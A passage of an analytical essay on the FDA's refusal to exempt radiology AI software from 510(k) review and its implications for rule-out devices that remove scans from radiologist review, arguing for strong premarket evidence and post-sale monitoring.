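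One reason was that an earlier clearance doesn't show that a company will develop its next product well. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency looked at all the devices it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put every application on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software.

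Harrison.ai drew a different conclusion from the same figure, arguing in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that if every application runs into trouble, the FDA should re-examine the evidence it demands. A hold rate of 100% does suggest that companies find the requirements hard to understand or meet. But the FDA eventually cleared these devices, so the review presumably led companies to fix at least some of the problems before clinics used the software. Under the petition, an eligible company could have sold a similar product without anyone outside the company checking its tests.

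The FDA also objected that makers would decide for themselves how much monitoring each device needed, and that the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate their plans. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency also cited the limits of monitoring after sale and suggested change control plans as an alternative.

For rule-out devices, the most important reason concerns whether users would notice a problem. Before exempting a class II device from 510(k) review, the FDA considers whether users can readily detect changes in the device before they cause harm, or whether such changes would not materially increase the risk. The petition argued that radiologists would detect them by looking at the images. The FDA disagreed, because the true diagnosis often isn't known until after the software has contributed to a mistake. Carey notes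 that in breast screening, a physician often needs a biopsy to tell whether the software was right.

### What the refusal means for removal

The refusal leaves open how the FDA will treat rule-out devices, since the petition didn't include them. Companies can still seek De Novo authorisation or premarket approval. But the FDA's reasoning applies even more strongly to software that removes scans from review. If radiologists can't reliably notice that software has become less accurate when they see every image, they can't notice it from images they never see.

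Harrison.ai wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone in place of reader studies, partly because clinicians routinely verify what the software recommends. That reason could apply to assistive software, but not to software that removes scans from review, because no clinician looks at those scans.

A maker of a rule-out device should therefore expect to need strong evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards. The FDA could write the monitoring into the special controls, for instance by requiring separate checks for each make of machine, rereading of a random sample and links to a cancer registry. Accepting weaker evidence before sale in exchange would be risky, because in the programme of 100,000 women, software with a doubled miss rate would remove about 180 extra cancers from radiologist review during the six years that the 5% audit needs to detect the increase.
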